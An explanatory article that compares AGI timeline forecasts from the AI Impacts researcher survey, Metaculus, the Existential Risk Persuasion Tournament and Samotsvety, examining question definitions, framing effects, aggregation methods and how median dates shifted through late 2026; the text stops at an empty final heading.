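# AGI timelines compared: the AI researcher survey, Metaculus and superforecasters

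## The three forecasts and what each one measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and about when such a system will arrive. Forecasts of its arrival are called AGI timelines, and writers usually quote them as a median date, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. A forecaster whose median date is 2060 sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive later or never, and may still see a real chance that it will arrive in the 2030s.

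Many of the median dates cited for AGI come from three sources. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, polls researchers who have published at leading AI venues; its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) once, in 2022. It brought together experts and superforecasters, who are generalists who had forecast short-range questions accurately in earlier tournaments.

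Autumn 2022 is the best point for comparing the three forecasts. The survey closed on 3 August 2022, and the XPT forecasters made their last changes on 31 October. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written jointly with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the Metaculus dates for that day. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so none of the three groups had seen it.

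| Source | Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, June to August 2022 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 or 2060 |
| ESPAI, June to August 2022 | AI researchers | Full automation of labor (FAOL): machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2164 |
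| Metaculus, 31 October 2022 | Users of the site | Weak AGI question: a "weakly general" system passes a short list of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, 31 October 2022 | Users of the site | General AI question: a harder list, with a long adversarial Turing test and a robotics test | 2040 |
| XPT, 31 October 2022 | 32 to 34 superforecasters | "Advanced AI": one system passes four tests | 2060 (90% interval 2035 to 2120) |
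| XPT, 31 October 2022 | 9 AI domain experts | "Advanced AI": one system passes four tests | 2046 (90% interval 2029 to 2100) |

The dates span 136 years. Part of that spread comes from differences in the questions. The Weak AGI question sets an easier standard, and the researchers placed FAOL a century after HLMI although the two definitions are nearly the same. The twenty-year gap between 2040 and 2060 is harder to explain, because Metaculus users and superforecasters both forecast regularly and had the same public information in October 2022.

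The intervals in the XPT rows show how uncertain the forecasters were. Each participant gave the years by which they saw a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of AGI arriving, and the interval runs from the group's median 5% year to its median 95% year. It does not measure sampling error, which would be a separate and serious concern with nine people.

### The survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first ESPAI, which received 352 replies from the 1,634 researchers contacted. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with almost identical questions. The organisers listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and randomly divided the list between their survey and another team's. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they contacted about 4,271 people and received 738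 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. In 2023 they expanded the pool to six venues, wrote to about 20,000 addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

Because response rates were low, the people who answered may not be representative of AI researchers. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared random samples of people who did and did not answer in 2023. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and heavily cited researchers also replied less often. However, most of the demographic traits they checked had no significant link with views about HLMI. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so the survey date reflects the opinion of working researchers, few of whom had studied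 the question closely.

The survey asked each respondent only a random selection of its questions, and the HLMI and FAOL dates come from different people. In 2023, there were 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Half the respondents, chosen at random, gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead.

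Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to them, a smooth curve with a long tail into the far future. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability on person i's curve that HLMI exists within t years, the aggregate is the plain average over all N people:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The survey's median date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Grace (2022) called the result a "complicated aggregate forecast" in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and it is a different measure from the middle respondent's answer. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), by Max Roser, used the individual answers and found that half of the 356 people who answered the HLMI question in full gave a date before 2061. In 2022 the two methods happened to give similar dates.

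The survey's HLMI date has been published in two versions. AI Impacts first calculated 36.6 years to HLMI, rounded this to 37, and published 2059. A year and a half later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave the date as 2060, with a footnote attributing the shift to small code changes and better data cleaning. Both dates come from the same answers, so either can be used. The 2164 date for FAOL comes from the 2024 paper, because AI Impacts had not yet analyzed the FAOL answers in August 2022.

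The AI researcher survey did not reward respondents for accuracy. In 2023, AI Impacts offered each participant $50, or an equivalent, regardless of their answers, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The organisers also promised anonymity, so respondents did not risk their reputations.

### Metaculus

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast on its questions. On a question about a date, users spread probability over possible years, and they can revise their forecasts at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. People who write that "Metaculus predicts" something are referring to this community prediction.

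Because people choose which questions to answer, the community prediction has no response rate and does not represent a wider population. Roser's chart attributes the General AI date to 315 forecasters, whom Roser describes as people who are not AI experts but put their energy into making good forecasts.

When a question resolves, Metaculus scores each user's forecasts against the outcome and adds the scores to a public track record. Roser considers this feedback a reason to take the site seriously, citing research in which groups with good feedback and the right incentives forecast surprisingly well. This argument is weaker for AGI than for an election, because a user who forecast on the General AI question in 2022 could expect to wait about eighteen years for a score. Any discipline had to come from habits formed on shorter questions.

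Metaculus forecasts are revised continuously, so a Metaculus date needs to be given with the day it was recorded. Our World in Data reports that the community prediction on general AI was 2058 in March 2022 and 2040 in July, after a run of impressive AI results in the spring. The March prediction was within two years of the date that the researchers and the superforecasters each gave later that year, so the gap in the table opened in about four months.

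### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In the 2010s his group won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, largely by putting the top 2% of performers together in elite teams. These were the original superforecasters, and they stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, mostly short-term ones about geopolitics and economics.

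The XPT's organisers wanted to compare superforecasters with specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Hadshar counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Those two numbers may be reversed, since Grace and colleagues cite 88 superforecasters answering the tournament's question on human extinction. The experts came from several fields, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and "domain expert" here means someone answering questions in their own field.

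The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants made forecasts individually, then refined them in discussion with teammates, and each team wrote up the main arguments for higher and lower numbers. Participants could not change their answers after 31 October, so the XPT date, like the survey's, reflects opinion at one point in time, though XPT participants had months to debate their forecasts first.

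Accuracy was hard to reward on the XPT's long-run questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary tournaments depend on feedback, which comes too slowly to be useful on questions about the end of the century. For these questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' forecasts. The hope is that people will reason carefully if they have to predict what a careful group will conclude. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose answers did become known, randomly assigning people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or a control group with neither. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group.

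That is good evidence that the method motivates forecasters to make an effort. But the method cannot correct an error that the whole group shares, because a forecaster who expects colleagues to be wrong earns more by matching them. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued written rationales to encourage participants to share what they knew.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views on threats to humanity. Hadshar found that the spread of the superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament as they converged on 2060, while the spread among the few AI experts grew by 35%.

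The superforecasters knew of the other two forecasts when they made their own. In its write-up, one team cited the survey's 2059 and a Metaculus date of 2042 for AGI, and noted that the Metaculus date had recently moved 15 years earlier. Team members wrote elsewhere that Metaculus had a solid record and that it might be wise to defer to it somewhat. The three sources are therefore not fully independent, and the superforecasters' later date can't be explained by their not having heard the case for an earlier one.

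### How the first comparisons read the gap

In November 2022, before the XPT results were public, Roser made a chart comparing the forecasts of 812 experts across three surveys, Metaculus users, and a model by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when the computing power to train a "transformative" AI would become affordable. Cotra's median date moved from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. Roser concluded that there was no consensus and that individual experts were very unsure of their own dates, but that most people who had studied the matter saw an even chance of transformative AI within 50 years. Roser thought public debate did not yet reflect that view.

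Roser didn't need to explain the difference between 2040 and 2060, because it hardly matters when deciding whether to take the prospect of AGI seriously. But someone planning a career or a regulation around the date needs to know why the forecasts differ.

In a July 2023 post on this difference, Hadshar judged the XPT's definition of advanced AI harder to meet than Metaculus's Weak AGI question and easier than its General AI question. If the superforecasters had agreed with Metaculus, their date should have fallen between 2028 and 2040. It was twenty years after 2040, so a stricter definition cannot explain the later date.

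Hadshar also argued that the superforecasters expected human-level AI later than machine-learning researchers did, though only "under certain assumptions". The argument relies on running Cotra's model with some of the superforecasters' answers, on matters such as the price of computing, which gives a median date of about 2080 for transformative AI. HLMI is arguably harder to reach than transformative AI, so it should come later still, but earlier surveys of researchers had put it between 2060 and 2068. This inference takes several steps, and the superforecasters never forecast how much computation the training would take, which is a central input to the model. The surveys in the comparison also dated from 2016 to 2019.

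A questionnaire after the tournament gave firmer support. It asked directly about AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labor, or change the economy as profoundly, and the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of such AI by 2070. The questionnaire offered no reward and involved no discussion. Hadshar declined to say which group to believe, writing that this depends on the reader's prior views and on whose forecasts the reader expects to be accurate.

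The gap between the autumn 2022 dates does not separate people who know AI from people who know forecasting. On their headline question, the superforecasters gave 2060, close to the date from the survey of 738 researchers, while the XPT's own AI experts gave 2046, closer to the amateurs on Metaculus. The two groups of practised forecasters were therefore twenty years apart, and the two groups of AI experts thirteen or fourteen. The comparison between AI experts is less reliable because it depends on nine people. The experts from all fields, 23 or 24 people including those nine, also gave 2046.

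## Putting the forecasts on the same footing: definitions, framing and averaging

The superforecasters and the researchers gave almost the same date in autumn 2022, but the match is misleading because the two groups were forecasting different events. They also answered in different formats, and the organisers combined the answers by different methods. Any of these differences can move a median date by years or decades.

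### What each question requires

The survey's definitions of HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation) contain no tests. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so a machine that could replace surgeons would count even if no hospital bought it.

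The two Metaculus questions and the XPT question instead list tests that a single AI system must pass.

| Test | Weak AGI question | XPT "advanced AI" | General AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile on SAT maths | "High competency" on questions from many fields | At least 75% on every subject in a large question set, and 90% on average |
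| Programming | None | "High competency" on interview-level APPS problems | 90% of interview-level APPS problems right at the first attempt |
| Video game | *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 100 hours of play | *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 100 hours of play | None |
| Robotics | None | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for the most humanlike chatbot. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." APPS is a collection of programming problems.

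The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has the least demanding definition, based on four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. In the background text, Anthony cites expert surveys about HLMI and proposes to narrow their wide ranges. Readers may therefore treat the survey and Metaculus forecasts as competing dates for one event, although a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

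The General AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires only that "at least some humans" could complete its tests. Nobody has to run the tests if the developers credibly state that an existing system could pass them, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide so by majority vote. This should bring the question's date forward a little.

The tests support Hadshar's ranking of the XPT list between the Weak AGI and General AI questions. The XPT list has a harder Turing test than the Weak AGI question, and that probably matters more than the other items. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even the easier version is the hardest of the four Weak AGI tests, because it is the only adversarial one. The XPT list leaves out the model car, which should make its date earlier than the General AI date.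 Including the game *Montezuma's Revenge* has a slight opposite effect, since a system could in principle build the car but fail at the game.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrongly describes the superforecasters as "using the same definition as Metaculus", and its summary table lists robotic manipulation as part of that definition. The XPT's definition included the Atari game instead of the robotics requirement in Metaculus's General AI question. The table makes a similar mistake about Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, whose definition Hadshar quotes as a single adversarial Turing test against a very capable human. For the superforecasters, the error hides part of their disagreement with Metaculus, because they gave a later date for an easier event.

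Metaculus users forecast on both of the site's lists, so their answers show how much the wording matters within one community. In October 2022 their two dates were twelve years apart. Around the end of October 2025 they were October 2027 and June 2033, less than six years apart. By December 2026 the date for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to April 2030. The XPT list falls between the two, so the superforecasters' 2022 date was presumably 20 to 32 years later than the one Metaculus users would have given for the same tests.

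HLMI is more demanding than any of the lists because it requires machines to do "every task". As 80,000 Hours points out, the Metaculus definition includes nothing about carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, and a system could satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs. The lists are stricter in one smaller respect, because they require one unified system, whereas many specialised machines could achieve HLMI together.

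HLMI should come later than advanced AI, so a group that gives 2060 for HLMI disagrees with one that gives 2060 for advanced AI. The superforecasters were more sceptical than the researchers. They also gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in their follow-up questionnaire, while the researchers' 2022 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

### Why "all occupations" comes 69 years after "all tasks"

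The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Yet the gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. Differences between the researchers can't explain the gap, because the organisers randomly assigned who answered which question.

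Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they identify two differences between the questions besides the wording. One is that only the people answering about HLMI had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a researcher who feared a war or an economic collapse could reasonably give a later date for FAOL.

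The survey's curves suggest that disruption explains only a small part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original method and found a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051, when the chance of HLMI had already passed 50%. Disruption could explain that difference only if respondents expected it to prevent at least three in five of the cases in which machines would otherwise be able to do every job by 2051, which would be an extremely pessimistic forecast.

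The other difference is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. They had therefore already thought about a job that is hard to automate when they reached the FAOL question, while HLMI respondents were not asked these questions first.

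This is more convincing, but the prompt about the last occupation cannot be the whole explanation. In the survey's chart, surgeons and AI researchers come after HLMI, and respondents gave those dates before they reached the prompt. So does solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, a single task, even though HLMI includes every task. This suggests that researchers give later dates when they picture something specific and difficult than when they consider "every task" in the abstract.

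80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines have become better at every task. The definition tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, though some may have forgotten. The occupations they expected to be automated last are stronger evidence against the idea. When Grace and colleagues sorted these answers, the largest group was computing and mathematics with 91, and few people would keep a programmer just for being human. The next largest groups were the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

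One other estimate from the survey favours the earlier date. Researchers said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

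Most writers have used the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that reported either figure. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the survey's respondents were given probabilities and named years (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half were given years and named probabilities (the fixed-years framing). Adamczewski published the median answers on HLMI before any curve-fitting.

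| Fixed probabilities: chance of HLMI | Median answer | Fixed years: time from 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

People from the same population, asked about HLMI in the same month, gave different forecasts depending on whether they had to name a year or a probability. Those who named a year put the 50% point 20 years away, in 2043, while those who named a probability gave HLMI only a 30% chance by 2043 and reached 50% after 40 years, in 2063.

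The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings still give different forecasts after curve-fitting and averaging. Grace and colleagues report 17 years for the half of respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years for the half given fixed years, and the published 2047 comes from pooling them. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. The framing effect does not cancel the shift towards earlier dates, since even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that both halves together gave in 2022.

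The FAOL date is even less secure. In the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, the furthest point on the questionnaire. The year when typical answers to this framing reach 50% therefore depends on how the fitted curve continues after 2073. The HLMI question stopped at 40 years because an earlier survey had done so by mistake and the organisers wanted to keep the results comparable.

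Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on this subject is "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. That is a fair reading of these numbers, because a researcher with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive should be able to express it in either format.

The format of the question affected superforecasters' answers too. Hadshar reports that about 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. The two extra years cannot explain the difference. Among the XPT's experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

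XPT participants also named years, so their 2060 should be compared with the fixed-probabilities half of the survey. In 2023, the figure from that half was 2043. Answers in that half were about twelve years earlier than in 2022, so the 2022 figure was probably in the 2050s. Matching the formats therefore moves the researchers' date earlier and a little further from the superforecasters' date.

### Turning many answers into one date

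The gamma curve that the organisers fitted to each person's three answers has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points but generally misses a third. The original analysis chose the curve with the smallest total squared error,

L = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where each p is a probability from the respondent and each q is the fitted curve's probability for the same year. This formula treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, and that can distort what a person meant. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A one-in-ten doubt had become a doubt of one in five thousand.

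Adamczewski tried a formula that penalises such errors more heavily, and then a flexible curve that passes through all three points. Neither changed the combined result much, because most of the original fits were acceptable. He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose that three researchers give these probabilities of HLMI:

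| By | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 90% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2063 | 98% | 40% | 12% | 50% | 40% |
| 2083 | 100% | 50% | 18% | 56% | 50% |
| 2123 | 100% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

Averaging the probabilities gives a median date of 2063, while taking the middle probability in each year gives 2083. The mean probability is higher than the median probability in the early years because A is confident, and lower in the later years because C is doubtful. Adamczewski found this crossover for every milestone he examined.

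Averaging the years themselves does not give a useful figure. Some respondents wrote "never", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But with this method, a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% overrides all the others, and many respondents gave one.

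He used the median and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered the two questions different ways of asking the same thing.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

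(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose it for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. He has "moderate" confidence in pooling the HLMI and FAOL questions. The pooling probably accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073, since he found that his method and the original one give similar median dates when the two questions are kept apart.

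Pooling can be defended because readers will remember one number whatever the organisers publish, and because the organisers already pool the two framings. But the pooled date, 2073, falls between two sets of answers that contradict each other, and averaging them does not resolve the contradiction. The 2073 date is best used as a reminder of how much the popular 2047 date leaves out.

Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% years, along with the spread of opinion, instead of a 50% date. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half putting the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

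### The disagreement that remains

Differences in question wording explain the most extreme dates in the 2022 comparison, 2028 and 2164. The question format and the method of averaging answers add another decade or two of uncertainty to any date from the survey.

These adjustments do not close the gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters. Averaging cannot explain it, because both dates are medians of individual forecasts. The XPT asked superforecasters to name a year for a fixed probability. That format produced the earlier answers in the researcher survey, so it is unlikely to have made the XPT's date late. The two groups held different beliefs about how fast AI would advance.

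## Why Metaculus still runs shorter: who answers, how they reason and when they update

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so a question about AGI may attract people who already expect a great deal from AI. 80,000 Hours makes this argument in a review of five groups: leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers, Metaculus users, the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety, describing the Metaculus forecasts as "seemingly drawn from people who are unusually into AI". It finds weaknesses in every group and concludes that expert opinion can neither establish that AGI is coming soon nor rule it out.

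The review gives no data on who the Metaculus users are. Its summary table lists their interest in AI as both a strength and a weakness, and both could be right. Someone who follows AI closely may know of developments that others have missed. But people who think AGI is near are also more likely to follow AI, and a group of such people will give early dates even if they have no special knowledge.

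AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how its researcher survey tried to avoid selection bias and offers some evidence on whether it succeeded. The organisers described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so as not to attract people with strong views. About 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little thought, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. That check covers risk rather than dates, but Metaculus could do something similar by comparing forecasts from users who mostly answer AI questions with those from users who forecast on a wide range of topics.

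Eli Lifland, a co-founder of Samotsvety, distrusts Metaculus for nearly the opposite reason. In a post for Samotsvety (2022), he complained that the site encourages shallow forecasts on very many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading one long report on AI risk. His claim, like the one in the review, is an impression, but if it is right, the typical forecaster on the General AI question is a casual generalist.

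### A team with forecasting skill and an interest in AI

Samotsvety is a useful test of whether Metaculus's early date came from poor forecasting, because the team recruited most of its members for their strong records on public forecasting sites. If poor forecasting were the cause, Samotsvety should have given a later date.

Samotsvety (2023) gave almost the same date. Its January 2023 forecast put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median date of 2041. That date is the average of eight members' median dates, which ranged from 2034 to 2060. Epoch AI, the research group that requested the forecast, rated it the best judgment-based forecast in a literature review but did not endorse its conclusion.

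A lack of forecasting skill is therefore a poor explanation for Metaculus's date. Selection may still have affected Samotsvety's forecast, because the eight members volunteered, and the team warned that those who found AI important might have been more likely to take part. Samotsvety's record also came mostly from questions that resolved within a year.

Earlier answers give a rough idea of how much selection matters. In September 2022, eleven members forecast AGI under nearly the same economic definition as the one used in the XPT's follow-up questionnaire. Lifland separated out the five who, before joining, had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

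| Group | People | Chance of AGI | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, all who answered | 11 | 32% | 2042 |
| Samotsvety, not previously engaged in effective altruism | 5 | 26% | 2042 |
| XPT superforecasters, follow-up | 78 | 13% | 2070 |
| XPT AI experts, follow-up | 23 | 20% | 2070 |
| XPT experts from all fields, follow-up | 59 | 25% | 2070 |

The five gave a slightly lower figure than the whole team, as the selection argument predicts. But their 26% is still twice the superforecasters' 13%, even though their forecast allows 28 fewer years for AGI to arrive. Ties to effective altruism can explain only a small part of that difference, at least in this small sample.

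The team's forecasts rose between September and January. Almost the same people took part both times, so selection cannot explain the rise. Members said they had spent more time on the question and on using the latest systems. They had also moved from statistical base rates towards thinking through AI progress year by year. A change in wording might explain part of the rise, because the January question replaced the economic definition with a Turing test.

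### Experts and superforecasters on identical questions

The XPT allows a cleaner comparison because its AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same months under the same rules. The fourteen-year gap between their answers, 2046 and 2060, must therefore come from differences between the two groups. Participants also estimated when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while the AI experts gave 9% and 46%.

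Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the one on advanced AI, and there is direct evidence that such small groups are unreliable. The tournament and the follow-up questionnaire both asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Five AI experts who answered both times had a median of 25% in the tournament. In the follow-up, the median among 23 AI experts was 5%. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, at 2.75% and 3%. The fourteen-year difference could easily have been much smaller with more experts.

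The follow-up had more respondents, but some of its answers contradict each other. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of that rapid growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The AI experts made the same mistake, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The lack of any reward or discussion may explain the carelessness.

The superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 is also hard to reconcile with their tournament forecast of a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. The definitions explain some of the gap, because the XPT's four tests set a lower standard. The gap with the Bostrom question is harder to explain. Superforecasters gave about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which implies roughly 40% by 2070 if the probability rises in a straight line. For both forecasts to hold, they would have to expect Bostrom to announce AGI well before machines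 could cheaply replace human labor. The follow-up is good evidence that the superforecasters were sceptical, but its answers are too inconsistent to give a date for AGI.

### Recent trends against 75 years of missed predictions

The XPT teams wrote down their reasons, which Hadshar quotes at length. One team said its members disagreed because they relied on different evidence. The few who expected advanced AI within a decade projected forward from the models of the previous year or two. Their teammates took "the long view", noting that people had been working on AI for about 75 years and had repeatedly predicted success too early.

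A simple rule shows what the long record implies if a forecaster uses nothing else. Some Samotsvety members gave weight to Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. If n years of trying have produced no success, the chance of success within the next m years is

P = m / (n + m + 1)

With n = 75, the chance is 21% over the next 20 years and reaches 50% only after 76 years, in 2098. The superforecasters' date of 2060 is much earlier, so they must have given recent progress considerable weight, though less than Metaculus users did.

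The choice between the two kinds of evidence depends largely on whether existing methods are enough. Some participants cited the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more data will reach AGI without another theoretical breakthrough. Anyone who accepts it can extend the trend to estimate a date. Others thought a breakthrough was still needed. Its date can't be extrapolated from a trend, so the historical record is a natural substitute. One team pointed out that earlier machine learning methods had also improved quickly before reaching their limits, and that a trendline doesn't show a slowdown until it begins.

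The warning is reasonable, but the record of missed predictions is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that AI forecasters have often been too optimistic, but it is little help in judging whether the systems of 2022 had the same limits as the ones that disappointed earlier forecasters. Another team conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI."

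One team also considered the Metaculus date but rejected it because its members thought the site's users were underestimating how hard it is for one system to generalise across several different tasks.

Some of the participants' reasons for a late date had little to do with how capable AI would be. They worried that no developer would bother to build a single system with all four abilities, or that researchers would lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The General AI question accepts a credible statement that a system could pass, so Metaculus users had less reason to worry about this. A small part of the gap may therefore still come from the wording rather than from disagreement about AI.

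In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. So two groups of forecasters could end up twenty years apart even if both had formed in the same way.

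### How the dates have moved since 2022

Timing cannot explain the original gap, since the Metaculus and XPT forecasts are from the same day in October 2022. But the two groups responded differently to the same news. Between March and July 2022, Metaculus's General AI date moved 18 years earlier, while the superforecasters cited several of that year's new models and still settled on 2060.

The shift toward earlier dates on Metaculus may have started before the best-known model releases of 2022. A commenter on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that the AGI date had drifted later throughout 2021, then turned around in about December. According to a calculation in another comment, the date was moving 16 years earlier per year, a pace that would have brought AGI by Halloween 2023.

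The pace did not last, and in 2025 the General AI date moved later for a time.

| Forecast recorded | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 2058 | 36 |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 |
| 6 December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The February 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which then had 1,499 forecasters and gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026. The October 2025 date comes from the listing beside Anthony's Weak AGI question. A year later, Metaculus showed a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The gap between the 25% and 75% dates had shrunk from eleven and a half years in February 2025 to eight and a half, so the forecast had become more certain as well as nearer.

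By 6 December 2026, the Metaculus forecast had moved about seven months earlier in six weeks and was back at April 2030, within two weeks of the date it gave in February 2025. The site lists *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), among the question's key factors. They all expect 2027 to bring an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The listing shows that Metaculus users had access to the arguments of a Samotsvety co-founder, though it doesn't prove that the post moved the date. Agreement between the two groups is therefore not fully independent evidence.

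Researchers also change their minds, but this shows only when they are surveyed again. Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The gap between 2047 and Metaculus's current 2030 therefore reflects both real disagreement and three years of AI progress that the researchers had not seen when they answered.

The much-quoted 2047 is no longer the latest survey result. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought", reports a newer round. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates that round to December 2024, so even the newer answers are two years old.

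### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

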